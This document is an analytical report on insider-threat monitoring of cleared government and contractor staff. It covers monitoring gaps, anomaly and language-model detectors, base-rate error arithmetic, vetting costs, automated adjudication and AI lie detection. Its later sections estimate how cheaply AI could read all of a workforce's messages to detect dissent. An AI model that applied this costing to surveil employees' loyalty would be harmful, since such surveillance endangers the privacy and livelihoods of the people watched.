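The minimum standards require agencies to monitor all classified networks. Directive 504 also covers unclassified systems that hold information about weapons or military operations. Agencies do not have to monitor their other unclassified networks this way, though some choose to. Much of an office's everyday conversation can take place on those networks. Cleared employees have already signed agreements acknowledging that the agency may monitor them on both classified and unclassified networks, so an agency that wanted to extend its monitoring would already have that acknowledgment.

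Coverage of classified networks is also incomplete. Many agencies use networks run by another agency, and they may see little of what their staff do there unless the operator shares its monitoring results. The task force urges both sides to agree in writing to share these results and to let the agency request closer observation. It also reports that monitoring software is difficult to install on some systems used for special access programmes, which are secret projects with extra restrictions on who may know about them. An agency may therefore see the least of what its engineers do on its most sensitive work.

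Mobile devices create another gap. An inspector general's audit of 73 devices from four defence organisations found incomplete records of who had them, according to Military Times' *Combatant commands mishandled classified mobile devices, audit finds* (2024). Biometric Update's *Classified DOD mobile devices found to have significant security holes* reported that several parts of the Department of Defense had also failed to set up robust monitoring of what people did on such devices.

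Companies do most of the monitoring on their own classified systems. Since 2016 the industrial security rules have required contractors with classified work to run insider-threat programmes. DCSA's *Information on Pending Insider-Threat Program Requirements for Industry*, issued before the change, listed the main duties as appointing a cleared senior official, training staff, assessing the programme and monitoring network activity. A company head who wanted to study his engineers would find this monitoring much more useful than continuous vetting, because the people who run it work for him.

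DCSA inspects these companies. In fiscal year 2025 it had about 470 industrial security staff and did more than 4,600 reviews, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026). It recorded 815 violations. Collins (2026), in *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight*, reports that nearly 60 percent were "data spills", in which classified information ended up on an unclassified system. These figures give some idea of how companies handle documents, but they don't measure how many companies read the monitoring data they collect.

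Office networks don't capture conversations over lunch, and people can also take their written conversations elsewhere. Even official business has moved to outside apps. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025) followed a request from senators to review the Defense Secretary's reported use of Signal, a private messaging service. Engineers who wanted to organise a refusal could use a similar app on their own phones, and they would have good reason to, since a banner on the network warns them that the government is monitoring what they do.

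### Monitoring that existed mainly on paper

Agencies have also struggled to carry out the required monitoring. In 2015 the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the military services did not yet fully comply with the standards for user activity monitoring. They lacked consistent resources and guidance from the department's senior insider-threat official.

GAO's *Insider Threats* (2015) found that only three of the six parts of the department it examined had established a baseline of normal activity. Without one, an analyst who sees that an engineer opened 300 files in an afternoon can hardly tell whether that is unusual for her job. GAO also found that the department had not identified an office to oversee the programme. A DoD Office of Inspector General summary of oversight reports issued between July 2018 and June 2019 still listed missing policies for implementing the minimum standards.

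In April 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard who had posted classified documents in an online chat group. That month the Department of Defense (2023) ordered its components to check immediately whether they were following existing rules on access controls, audit records and user activity monitoring on classified networks. The department's leaders still needed to check this more than eleven years after President Obama ordered agencies to build insider-threat programmes.

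After a 45-day review, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered the department to set up a joint office within 90 days to oversee user activity monitoring across all its networks, CNN (2023) reported. An official told Defense One (2023) that the department was making sure people used such tools "appropriately". These responses suggest the department already had monitoring tools but did not know how well its components were using them.

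Austin also told the Air Force to test ways of giving commanders and supervisors easier access to information from continuous vetting. This was meant to help them spot security risks sooner, but it would also give an employee's boss a fuller view of her life outside work.

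## Finding a rare insider in the logs

The agency now has the satellite engineer's keystrokes, files and messages, along with those of everyone else on the network. It still has to choose which of these records an analyst will look at, using anything from a one-line rule to a language model that writes a short report on the engineer.

### Rules, baselines and scores

The simplest method is a trigger, a fixed rule such as one that flags anyone who copies more than 100 files to a removable drive. An analyst can see immediately why it produced an alert, but it detects only behavior its author anticipated. A high limit misses small thefts, and a low one flags people who move data to test equipment as part of their job.

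Software can instead compare people with their own past. If the engineer usually copies five files a day and copies 80 today, she stands out, even though a colleague who maintains the archive copies 200 every day. Comparing her with her peers can then reveal an innocent explanation, such as her whole team copying data in the week before a launch. But if someone has stolen files since his first week, his baseline includes the theft, and the only person in a team with a particular job will look unusual beside his peers every day.

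A person can also be slightly unusual in many ways at once, which no single comparison would reveal. Anomaly models combine dozens of measurements into one score. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the records at random and gives high scores to those it separates from the rest after only a few splits. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary records. The worse it rebuilds a record, the higher the score.

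Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, describes a score based on a language model. Software writes out each employee's day as text, and developers train the model on the days of people with no recorded misuse. The model then goes through a new day one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives a probability for each token before seeing it. The score is the average surprise:

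score = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a day had four tokens and the model gave each a probability of 0.5, the score would be 0.69. If it gave the last one a probability of 0.01 instead, the score would rise to 1.67. The agency sends the highest-scoring days to an analyst. But a high score means only that the day was hard to predict, and a transfer to a new project could cause that as easily as a theft could.

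Angdembay found that the score also depended partly on who the worker was. The text for each day included a profile with organisational details and simulated personality traits. When the score counted every token, it ranked an insider's day of misuse above one of the same person's ordinary days 68 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. When it counted only the tokens that described activity, this rose to 85 percent. Even then, attaching another user's profile to a day raised the score for exactly the same activity.

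To help analysts see why the software flagged someone, researchers have looked inside the model for patterns that are more active on days of misuse. When Angdembay removed five such patterns from a detector, it became worse at predicting what people did, but no more so on days of misuse than on ordinary days. Angdembay also estimated that in 33 of 34 runs of these tests on seven language models, a modest change in how the tester chose the comparison would erase the measured effect. An engineer who asked why she had been flagged might therefore receive a precise-sounding explanation that meant very little.

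### A test at a real company

Companies rarely share recordings of their staff, so most researchers test detectors on invented employees. An important exception was Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS), a programme of DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. DARPA collected data on about 5,500 people at an unnamed company. A commercial monitoring tool captured roughly 1,000 actions per person per day, including logins, emails, instant messages, printing and opening files.

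The researchers assumed that all of this real activity was innocent. To test the detectors, an independent team led by CERT, a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University, invented insiders based on past cases and added their activity to the records of real users. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) reports the results for two months of 2012. The September data contained 13 altered users, whose invented misconduct covered 98 user-days (a user-day is one person's activity on one day). The October data contained six altered users and 44 user-days of misconduct.

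In the main scenario, three colleagues agreed over email and instant messages to steal the company's intellectual property and start a rival firm. They also copied files to removable drives, which gave the detectors much more evidence than conversation alone would have.

Senator and colleagues ran 484 experiments, drawing on more than 100 measurements of what people did. They judged each detector partly by its AUC, the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen user-day of misconduct above a randomly chosen ordinary one. A general anomaly model that compared people with their own past reached 0.970 in September, which sounds close to perfect. A detector designed for one kind of plot, in which a leader recruits others to steal, reached only 0.806. But an analyst cares more about what is at the top of the list:

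| User-days reviewed, from the top of the list | Misconduct found by the general model | Misconduct found by the plot detector |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 9 |
| 100 | 2 | 12 |
| 500 | 3 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 46 |
| 5,000 | 72 | 48 |

An analyst with time for 500 reviews would have found 43 of the 98 user-days of misconduct using the plot detector, and three using the general model. The general model's high AUC came mostly from ranking the misconduct above the many uneventful days near the bottom of the list, which nobody would have reviewed anyway.

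The plot detector did well because its designers had guessed roughly what the insiders would do. It skipped 33 of the 98 user-days because they did not fit the designers' assumptions. Another detector, which looked for unusual web browsing, did no better than chance because the invented insiders did little of interest on the web.

Senator and colleagues found the results encouraging but described their system as "not yet ready for deployment". Members of the team later tested combinations of methods on more data. *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, by Young, Memory and colleagues, covers eight months of data, and *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* covers 16. Both report that the prototype could find many kinds of insider activity inserted into the data without knowing the scenarios in advance. The ordinary staff in these tests were real but the insiders were scripted, so the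 experiments give better evidence of how many innocent people a detector would flag than of whether it would catch a spy, who might behave quite differently from the script.

### Language models and simulated staff

Most later work relies on a synthetic dataset also named after CERT. Version 5.2 follows 2,000 invented employees for 18 months and contains about 80 million log entries. Ninety-nine of the employees leak data, steal intellectual property or sabotage computers. Researchers like the dataset because it is public and they know who the insiders are.

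Flynt (2026) argues in *OrgForge-IT* that CERT has become a poor test. It contains none of the chat threads and project tickets of a modern office, and its insiders may be too easy to find. According to Flynt, existing detectors had average F1 scores of 0.99 on CERT and 0.83 on a newer simulation. F1 combines precision, the share of alerts that are right, with recall, the share of real cases that the detector finds.

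Language models can read logs, emails and chat together and give reasons for a verdict in ordinary prose. Researchers have tried several ways of using them:

- **Two models in sequence.** Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026), in *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, give one model ten consecutive events from a person's log, sometimes with similar events from that person's past. It returns 17 risk scores, for example for after-hours activity and the use of USB drives. A second model sees only the scores and labels each group of events as harmless or malicious.
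- **A vote.** Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RedChronos*, combine the verdicts of several models, giving more weight to those that did better on earlier tests. Their system also uses its own mistakes to rewrite its instructions. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, runs it in its security centre, where it can cut off an employee's access to the internal network before a person has looked at the case.
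- **One message at a time.** Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025), in *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, asked two commercial models to label 385 invented log messages, four of which were threats.
- **An investigation in stages.** Flynt simulated 51 days at a firm and had ten models pick out suspicious employees from a week of activity at a time. Each model then went through a suspect's full record and wrote a verdict that cited evidence.

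They reported these results:

| Test | Data | Threats found | False alarms | Tested on real staff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gelman and colleagues | 385 invented log messages | All four | Claude Sonnet 3.7: 9–11% of harmless messages; GPT-4o: 43–46% | No |
| Li and colleagues | Samples from CERT 4.2 and 5.2 | About 99% | About 2% of harmless samples | In use at a company, but without published error rates |
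| Alghamdi and colleagues | Logs of the 99 insiders in CERT 5.2 | 94% of malicious groups of events | About 86% of harmless groups | No |
| Flynt | Simulated firm with two insiders in the main test | Both, by all ten models | Between 1 and 39 of 48 innocent employees, depending on the model | No |

The figures for Alghamdi and colleagues are for their best version, and the 86 percent follows from their published precision and recall. Its F1 score was 64.1 percent, while a program that labelled every group of events malicious would have scored 63.1 percent on the same data. Six of their eight versions did worse than that. The low scores may be partly explained by their fairly small models and by their use of harmless events from just before and after an attack, which are the hardest to tell apart from malicious ones. They also warn that precision would be lower on an ordinary stream of logs.

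Li and colleagues report the lowest false-alarm rate among the tests on CERT, but they limited the harmless samples to fewer than 20,000, and the rate depends heavily on the choice of model. When they gave the same instructions to Llama 3.3, it flagged 64 percent of the harmless samples in version 4.2 of CERT. They say the system cut the number of logs that staff at Xiaohongshu had to analyse by about 90 percent, but they don't say how many threats it missed, so this figure doesn't show how well the system detects threats.

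Gelman and colleagues also gave both models 385 messages that contained no threats. Sonnet 3.7 flagged 45 of them and GPT-4o flagged 177. This may be partly because a model asked to look for threats tends to find some. Both models are now old, and Flynt's results suggest that better ones make fewer such mistakes. In that test, eight of the ten models each wrongly picked out only one innocent employee before the insiders became active.

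Judging the evidence was harder. In Flynt's simulation, a thief phones a colleague named Chris, and minutes later someone logs on to Chris's account from an unfamiliar device. All ten models connected the call with the login, but eight still labelled Chris a suspect, although he was the victim. Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 cleared him because he had kept using his own phone normally that day. These two models made no mistakes in their final verdicts, but the test was a single simulated firm with two insiders, so they had only a few people to judge correctly.

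The other insider, Tasha, was disgruntled. She wrote passive-aggressive messages, read other departments' tickets and logged on at odd hours, but she stole nothing. In Flynt's benchmark, flagging her is a correct result. A security team treats her messages as one clue among several, whereas anyone monitoring loyalty would be looking for the resentment itself.

Published error rates from real workplaces are scarce. *ADR* (2026) gives some for a related task, monitoring the AI agents that a company's employees use. Of the alerts that reached human analysts, 34 percent were real problems, 17 percent were real but harmless, mostly caused by the company's own security testers, and 49 percent were false. Many of the false alerts came from sessions that analysed large collections of code, which is ordinary work for a software engineer. A search for spies would have far worse error rates, because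 the most common real problem here was exposed passwords and similar credentials, which turn up much more often than spies.

### Why most alerts would be wrong

Suppose a government monitors one million people, of whom 100 are insider threats. Its software detects 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 999,900 people. It therefore produces 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alerts is correct.

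The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem:

share of alerts that are right = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

In this formula, b is the base rate (the share of people who are insiders), d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, raising the detection rate hardly makes alerts more reliable. Even if the software caught all 100 insiders, only about one alert in 101 would be correct. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009 percent, or one false alarm for every 11,000 innocent people.

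None of the tests on language models comes near that. If the best result from Li and colleagues held for people rather than log samples, about 1 alert in 190 would point to a real insider. Someone would also have to investigate every false alert, and DCSA already had 27,000 alert investigations waiting in June 2026.

A false-alarm rate is also hard to interpret without a time period. If the 1 percent rate applied to each day and innocent people were flagged at random, 92 percent of them would be flagged at least once in a year of 250 working days. In practice, the alerts would repeatedly flag people with unusual jobs or habits, which would make the analysts' work easier at the expense of those people.

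Agencies can do much better by requiring several signals before they act. If each signal has the same error rates as before and all are independent, the numbers improve quickly:

| Signals required | Insiders flagged | Innocent people flagged | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| 3 | 73 | 1 | 99% |

The agency then misses 27 insiders instead of ten. The large gains also depend on the signals being independent, and signals about the same person seldom are. A deadline can make an engineer work late, open more files and print more, all in the same week. If 30 percent of the innocent people who trigger the first signal also trigger the second, the software flags about 3,000 of them alongside the 81 insiders, and fewer than 3 percent of the people flagged are insiders.

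An insider-threat hub has good reason to combine network data with travel and financial records, because signals from different parts of life are more likely to be independent. But a divorce can cause debts, late nights and a poor performance review at once, so adding sources helps only to the extent that they don't share innocent causes.

An agency that ranks staff by several methods can investigate either the people who rank highly on every list or anyone who ranks highly on at least one. Senator and colleagues compared how four methods ranked the six altered users in the ADAMS data for October. One method placed three of the six near the middle of the workforce, so the first approach would have missed them. The least conspicuous of the six never ranked higher than about the top 3 percent, so catching all six with the second approach would have meant reviewing some 160 people from each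 list, though some people may have appeared on more than one.

These results depend on insiders being rare, but doubts about a project may be far more common. If 100 of a laboratory's 1,000 engineers had serious doubts, software with the same error rates would flag 90 of them and nine of their colleagues, so 91 percent of its alerts would be right. A leader looking for disaffection could therefore get a much higher share of correct alerts than an agency looking for spies. However, the 90 percent detection rate and 1 percent false-alarm rate are assumptions, and doubts may be harder to detect than theft.

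### AI screening of academics

The Pentagon is turning to automated screening for the university researchers it funds, including specialists in AI. Military Times reports that an inspector general found in May 2025 that the department had not asked for enough staff to check researchers' foreign ties. It had two people overseeing more than 27,000 awards. In January 2026 a directive required the department's AI office to identify tools for "automated vetting and continuous monitoring" and called for a common database of grants. These academics do research they are free to publish, so the plan extends continuous monitoring well beyond cleared staff.

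Earlier reviews give reasons for caution. In September 2025 the Republican-led House committee on China, which had used AI tools for part of its work, alleged in a report that the Pentagon had subsidised 1,400 papers involving partnerships with the Chinese government. University representatives told Military Times about two mistakes. The report named a state-backed laboratory in Wuhan as the sponsor of a collection of nine essays, when the laboratory had supported only one of them, which had no American authors or federal money. It also listed a paper by an author with Chinese military ties as Pentagon-funded, when the paper had only cited Pentagon-funded work.

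Two mistakes among 1,400 papers do not establish an error rate, but they show how true facts can produce a false link. The Wuhan laboratory had supported an essay in the collection, and the other paper referred to Pentagon-funded work. A hurried reviewer who checked only that the names matched would probably have approved both links.

People have made the same mistakes without AI. Under the China Initiative, a campaign against espionage during the first Trump administration, prosecutors charged dozens of scientists of Chinese descent and later dropped nearly all the charges. In about 30 percent of the initiative's 77 cases, prosecutors accused academics of hiding Chinese partners or funding, though often the academics had no duty to disclose them or the partners did not exist. A jury convicted only one professor, Charles Lieber of Harvard.

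Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities blames the use of stand-ins such as co-authorship, affiliation and nationality in place of real evidence. He expects AI trained on citation and affiliation records to inherit the same assumptions. These stand-ins are also far from independent. A researcher who grew up in China and still writes papers with former classmates may trigger all three, so a program that counted each as separate evidence would greatly overstate the case against her.

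Software also cannot check missing paperwork, and about 80 percent of the Air Force funding transactions that the inspector general sampled lacked documents that could reveal a conflict of interest. David Cattler, who led DCSA until September 2025, told Military Times that automation can sort through large numbers of duplicate alerts, but that human analysts must still assess context and intent. If the new tools flagged 1 percent of the 27,000 awards, two overseers would have 135 cases each. The Pentagon does not disclose the criteria or weights behind its assessments, so a researcher whom the software linked to the wrong laboratory might never learn what to correct.

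## What monitoring costs and which costs AI lowers

Software could flag those 270 awards in an afternoon, but the two overseers might need months to check them. An employer that monitors its staff has to pay to collect data, store it, read it, sort through the resulting alerts (known as triage) and investigate the serious ones. It also bears some of the harm when it reaches the wrong conclusion about someone. AI greatly lowers the cost of reading but has much less effect on the rest.

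### What DCSA charges

DCSA bills other agencies for its work, so its price list gives a rough idea of what each step costs. DCSA (2025) set these prices for the year beginning 1 October 2026:

| Service | Price |
|---|---|
| Check of a national criminal-history database | $6 |
| Credit check | $12 |
| Record search by an investigator | $275 |
| Search of publicly available online information | $280 |
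| Interview with someone who knows the person | $424 |
| In-depth interview with the person | $1,139 |
| Continuous vetting for a year, including adjudication | $94.80 |
| Secret investigation | $455 |
| Top Secret investigation | $5,890 |

One in-depth interview costs as much as 190 criminal-history checks. A Secret investigation is cheap because it relies mainly on records, and DCSA charges another $1,056 if something in the file requires an interview. Overbaugh testified that DCSA carried out 426,400 Secret-level investigations and 142,800 Top Secret-level ones in fiscal year 2025. DCSA's *Billing Rates & Resources* lists that year's basic fees as $415 for a Secret investigation and $5,355 for a Top Secret one. At those rates, the Secret investigations would have cost about $177 million and the Top Secret ones about $765 million.

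DCSA still lists prices for reinvestigations, so they can be compared with continuous vetting. For the Defense Department, a Top Secret reinvestigation with adjudication costs $3,580. Spread over five years, that is $716 a year, over seven times the price of continuous vetting. A Secret reinvestigation costs $690, or $69 a year over ten years. The department therefore saves money on people with Top Secret clearances but pays about $26 a year more for someone with a Secret clearance, like the satellite engineer. In return, it gets frequent checks instead of one every ten years.

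The fees also suggest that most alerts receive little follow-up. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article from a job board for cleared workers, reports about 1.13 new alerts that needed action per 100 enrolled people in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of roughly 4.5 a year. DCSA charges the Defense Department 95 cents more per person per month than it charges other agencies, mainly to cover adjudication and the investigations that adjudicators request. For 100 people, that is $1,140 a year, or about $250 per new alert. This is less than the price of a single record search, so the fee can cover the work only if most alerts need very little of it.

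Prices are an imperfect guide to costs, however, because their changes reflect DCSA's finances more than the work an investigation takes. The price of a Top Secret investigation fell from $5,596 in fiscal year 2018 to $4,435 in 2024, before rising to its present level. According to NIH's *For Administrators*, DCSA held or lowered its rates for six years to return surplus cash to its customers, then began moving towards charging the full cost in 2026.

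The computer system, NBIS, is also projected to cost another $2.2 billion through 2031, according to the job-board article. Over five years, that would be about $110 a year for each of the 4 million people DCSA's vetting services cover, which is more than the continuous vetting fee. But the fees may already include part of this, and NBIS will also handle new applicants. GAO describes it as a system for most federal agencies and more than 13,000 outside organisations that work with the government.

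### A formula and a worked example

These costs fit into a simple formula:

annual cost = N × (c + r) + A × (t + q × v)

Here N is the number of staff, c is the yearly cost of collecting and storing one person's data, and r is the cost of reading it. A is the number of alerts a year, t is the cost of triaging each one, q is the share of alerts that someone investigates, and v is the cost of an investigation. Wrong decisions add W × h, where W is their number and h is the average harm from each.

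This illustrative example uses assumed figures. A laboratory has 5,000 engineers, and each one writes and receives 15,000 words a day, slightly more than the estimate for the satellite engineer. At 250 words a minute, reading all 75 million words would take 5,000 hours a day. That would require 625 people, each reading for eight hours a day without a break. At $150,000 each, they would cost about $94 million a year.

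If each engineer produces 15,000 words a day, or about 20,000 tokens, a laboratory of 5,000 engineers produces 100 million tokens a day, or 25 billion in a year of 250 working days. At $2 per million tokens, a language model could read everything for $50,000 a year, or $10 per engineer.

Suppose the laboratory flags 1 percent of its engineers each month, which makes 600 flags a year. Triage takes two hours per flag, and one flag in five needs another 90 hours of investigation, so the average is 20 hours. At $75 an hour, each flag costs $1,500 and all 600 cost $900,000. If monitoring software and storage cost $200 per engineer, the totals are as follows:

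| | With human readers | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Collection and storage | $1 million | $1 million |
| Reading | $94 million | $50,000 |
| Triage and investigation | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Total | about $96 million | about $1.95 million |
| Per engineer | about $19,000 | $390 |

AI cuts the total cost by about 98 percent, and almost half of what remains pays for people to review the flags. Six full-time staff could do that review, which takes 12,000 hours. East Germany's security service employed tens of thousands of people. A leader would also find it much easier to choose six people he trusts, and pay them well, than to do so with 625.

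The assumed cost of $1,500 per flag is close to what DCSA would charge in one case. An agency outside the Defense Department that asked DCSA to look into the satellite engineer's drunk-driving arrest would pay $1,504 for a record search, an in-depth interview and the processing fee. But $75 an hour may be too low for government staff. *Contract Administration*, from the Department of War (the Defense Department's newer name), sets a rate of $116.61 an hour for Air Force staff who administer contracts for other federal agencies. At that rate, reviewing the flags would cost $1.4 million.

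### Changing the assumptions

The price of reading depends on what the model reads and how often. Each row below makes one change to the example:

| Change | Annual cost of reading |
|---|---|
| None | $50,000 |
| The model also writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning about each engineer every day, at $10 per million | $112,500 |
| Reading costs $10 per million tokens | $250,000 |
| Every day, the model reads each engineer's last 20 working days together | $1 million |
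| The laboratory runs the model on its own secure computers, for an extra $2 million | $2.05 million |
| The model also views a screen image from every ten seconds of the day | $9.5 million |

Reading the last 20 working days together matters most for detecting disaffection, because one day's messages may not show that someone's attitude has changed. This costs 20 times as much as reading each day alone, but still only $200 per engineer a year. Secure computers would be a much heavier burden for a small company. A firm with 200 engineers could have each day's text read alone for $2,000 a year, but the extra $2 million for secure computers would add $10,000 per engineer.

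Screen images are much more expensive to use than text. The table is based on 2,520 images per engineer per day and 1,500 tokens per image, which gives nearly 190 times as many tokens as the text. At $10 per million tokens, reading the images would cost about $47 million, half as much as the human readers. If storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, keeping five years of text would cost about $135 a year, while keeping five years of images would cost $750,000 a year.

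An employer can avoid most of this by recording screen images only for people it has already flagged, as in the two-stage approach that DTEX sells. If 50 people were flagged at any time, viewing their screens would cost about $95,000 a year at the original token price.

The number of flags can change the total even more. If the software wrongly flagged 1 percent of engineers each day instead of each month, the laboratory would have 12,500 flags a year. Reviewing them would cost almost $19 million and occupy 125 full-time staff. This could easily happen by accident, because AI can read everything cheaply. Human analysts who relied on triggers would not have checked most days, but a model that reads everything assesses 1.25 million engineer-days a year, and any of them could produce a false alarm. The laboratory could raise the score needed for a flag, but it would then miss more of the people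 it was looking for.

### Automated decisions in vetting today

The government has used automation to lower the cost of adjudication since 2010, long before it had language models that could read a case file. Youpa, Baweja and colleagues (2018), in *Tier 1 and Tier 3 eAdjudication Business Rule Validation*, describe how the software handles a Secret case:

1. It confirms that the file is machine-readable and that the investigating agency has marked it "No Issues".
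2. It compares the applicant's answers on the questionnaire with a list of acceptable ones.
3. It checks that every required part of the investigation is there and has an acceptable result.
4. It searches internal security files for incidents reported since the investigation began.

The software approves a case that passes every check and sends any other case to a human adjudicator. It cannot reject anyone, and it does not weigh an old debt against ten years of good conduct as an adjudicator might.

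Youpa and colleagues cite a Defense Department estimate that the original rules saved nearly $3.2 million, equal to the salaries of about 28 people. According to DVIDS, a military news service, an early version of the software decided 110,000 cases in a year, or 24 percent of the department's Secret applications. If the two figures describe similar periods, the software saved about $29 per case, probably because adjudicators never spent very long on a clean file.

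The rules are so cautious that the satellite engineer's case would have gone to a person if she had misremembered the month she graduated. *eAdjudication* (Baweja, Morse and colleagues, 2020) tested changes to the rules on 6,331 Secret-level cases. Investigators had marked only about a third of these as free of issues, so at least 4,200 needed human review under the existing rules. Human adjudicators had approved all but one of the 6,331.

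Baweja and colleagues cut false alarms by 8.9 percent for Secret cases and 19 percent for a lower level of investigation by having the software accept more kinds of results, such as an employment inquiry that came back undeliverable. They concluded that further changes of this sort would bring diminishing returns. Credit reports caused the most false alarms, and a language model might reduce these by reading applicants' explanations of late payments. But the Secret sample included only one unfavourable decision, so the test provides almost no evidence on whether looser rules would let the wrong people through.

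DCSA's *e-Adjudication* offers the service to other agencies for these two levels of investigation. Overbaugh says DCSA is also extending automated rules to some public trust decisions and to interim Secret clearances, which let people start work before their investigation is complete.

DCSA now wants AI to do more of the work before a decision. In June 2026 Mark Nehmer, who leads analytics and innovation there and also made the claim about cutting months to hours, said the agency was trying to have AI make "little tiny decisions" and pass a package of evidence to a human. DiMolfetta reports that Nehmer hoped a senior analyst would review the package and reach exactly the same conclusion. Nehmer did not say which systems DCSA would use.

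Checking an application for missing fingerprints would be a small decision of this kind. The Performance Accountability Council reports that investigating agencies rejected 2.9 percent of cases for problems like this in the April to June 2026 quarter, and that each rejection took an average of 12.5 days to resolve. Software that detected the problem before submission could prevent that delay.

However, shortening an investigation may not save much money. Investigations for high-risk positions, which include Top Secret cases, took DCSA an average of 82 days that quarter. At the Air Force's hourly rate, the $5,890 fee would pay for only about 50 hours of work. Most of the 82 days are spent waiting for somebody to answer a request or for an investigator to become free. AI could greatly shorten that wait and still leave people to do most of the 50 hours of work.

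The cybersecurity chief of the National Security Agency also said such tools could speed up work that takes days or weeks (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA looks to AI to help analysts sift through vast data troves*).

### Could AI take over triage and investigation?

In the laboratory example, triage costs $90,000 a year and investigation $810,000, so a model that handled all the triage would save only a tenth of the review cost. Triage matters more where alerts are numerous and mostly trivial. An agency that received 500,000 alerts a quarter and spent ten minutes on each would need about 167 full-time staff. If nine in ten alerts were trivial, software that could safely close them would free most of those staff for other work.

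The software could close an alert about a real threat, and nobody would look at it again. In *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties*, Sternstein (2026) reports that experts warn AI errors could hide real espionage if people do not make the final judgment. An agency can have staff recheck some of the closed alerts, but threats are so rare that a small sample will probably miss the mistakes. When the Defense Department introduced automated adjudication, it periodically audited a random 1 percent of cases. If AI closed 100,000 alerts and wrongly closed 20 of them, a 1 percent sample would have an 18 percent chance of including at least one of the 20. The agency would learn more by planting invented threats among the alerts and counting how many the software closed.

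Investigation offers larger savings. AI can gather records, put events in order and draft a summary, and if this halved the hours, the laboratory would save about $405,000 a year. But a reviewer who sees only the finished package may not notice what the software left out. In Flynt's simulation, for example, a summary of the evidence against Chris, the thief's victim, would have looked convincing if it left out his normal use of his own phone. People also tend to accept a computer's advice even when other information contradicts it (automation bias), so the review might cost less only because the reviewer had stopped checking.

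Interviews are the hardest part of vetting to hand over to AI. A DCSA slide from May 2025 shows a computer-generated interviewer questioning a clearance applicant while language models analyse the sound, video and transcript to judge the applicant's emotions. A human investigator watches and types in questions. Defense News obtained the slide through a records request, according to Military Times' *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026). A related project, Polygraph+, includes AI scoring and thermal cameras that detect signs of stress. Budget documents put its cost at $31 million.

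DCSA has since backed away from some of this. After reporters asked about criticism from lawyers and scientists, the agency said its current polygraph research uses no language models or other generative AI and does not analyse faces or voices. It left open whether it would use these methods later, and did not address other models that researchers had been developing to find deceptive patterns in speech and writing.

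Good evidence supports the critics of AI lie detection. Research suggests that AI which analyses speech, voices or faces identifies lies about half the time, no better than chance, according to Military Times. David Markowitz, who studies AI and human communication at Michigan State University, said he had seen no reliable signs of deception that either people or AI could use. Even a detector that was right 75 percent of the time would be of little use in routine interviews. If 10 of 1,000 people lied, it would catch seven or eight of them and wrongly flag about 248 people who told the truth.

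AI can still make interviews cheaper without judging anyone's honesty, for example by transcribing them and comparing the answers with the file. Virtual interviews, which Overbaugh listed among the improvements DCSA had yet to make, would save investigators' travel time. Someone would still have to ask the engineer why she copied the files and decide whether to believe her.

If the laboratory nevertheless let AI handle all 600 flags and decide whom to remove, it would save up to $900,000 a year in staff time. If replacing an engineer and making up for the lost work cost $300,000, the saving would disappear once AI wrongly removed three more people than human reviewers would have, or 0.5 percent of those flagged. If human reviewers wrongly removed 1 percent and AI wrongly removed 5 percent, the laboratory would lose 24 more engineers, at a cost of $7.2 million. These figures exclude the harm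 to the engineers and the cost of colleagues who leave in protest.

The result depends on what the employer does with a flag. A leader who only wanted to know whom to watch more closely could tolerate many more mistakes, because a wrongly flagged engineer would keep working and might never find out. He could also quietly move her to a less sensitive project. That would cost less than dismissing her, but he would still have to fill her old job.

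## From security risk to loyalty: what software can infer about dissent

A leader relying on software will watch or move the right engineers only if it is right about what they think. Their thoughts are harder to check than their actions. If the satellite engineer copies test data to a disc, her workstation logs it, and an investigator can find the disc and ask her manager whether she needed the data. But the investigator has no comparable physical evidence to look for if software reports that she has become disloyal.

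### Why disloyalty is hard to label

DCSA can estimate how much sooner its record checks find problems because an arrest has a date. According to Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization*, senior DCSA official Mark Livingston said in 2024 that continuous vetting found potentially damaging information seven years and one month sooner than reinvestigation had for people with Secret clearances, and two years and seven months sooner for those with Top Secret clearances. Disaffection has no such date, since an engineer may dislike her project for a year before she admits it to herself, and may change her mind again after a good meeting.

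This matters because developers usually train and test a detector on labelled examples, meaning cases whose answers they already know. For theft, they can use confirmed cases or invent some, as researchers in the ADAMS programme did. Spanish police have used VeriPol, a program that flags robbery reports that may be false based on patterns in the written statements, according to Digital Trends' *The Pentagon wants an AI lie detector, despite an old problem*. Detectives can sometimes find out later whether the robbery happened.

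A developer training a model to detect disloyalty would have to use a proxy for the labels. If managers labeled the engineers they considered disloyal, the model would learn to predict whom managers dislike. Resignations are easier to count, but people also leave for better pay, and someone with serious doubts may stay for years because she has a mortgage. Employers can ask about attitudes directly in staff surveys, but the engineers who trust them least have the most reason to give a safe answer.

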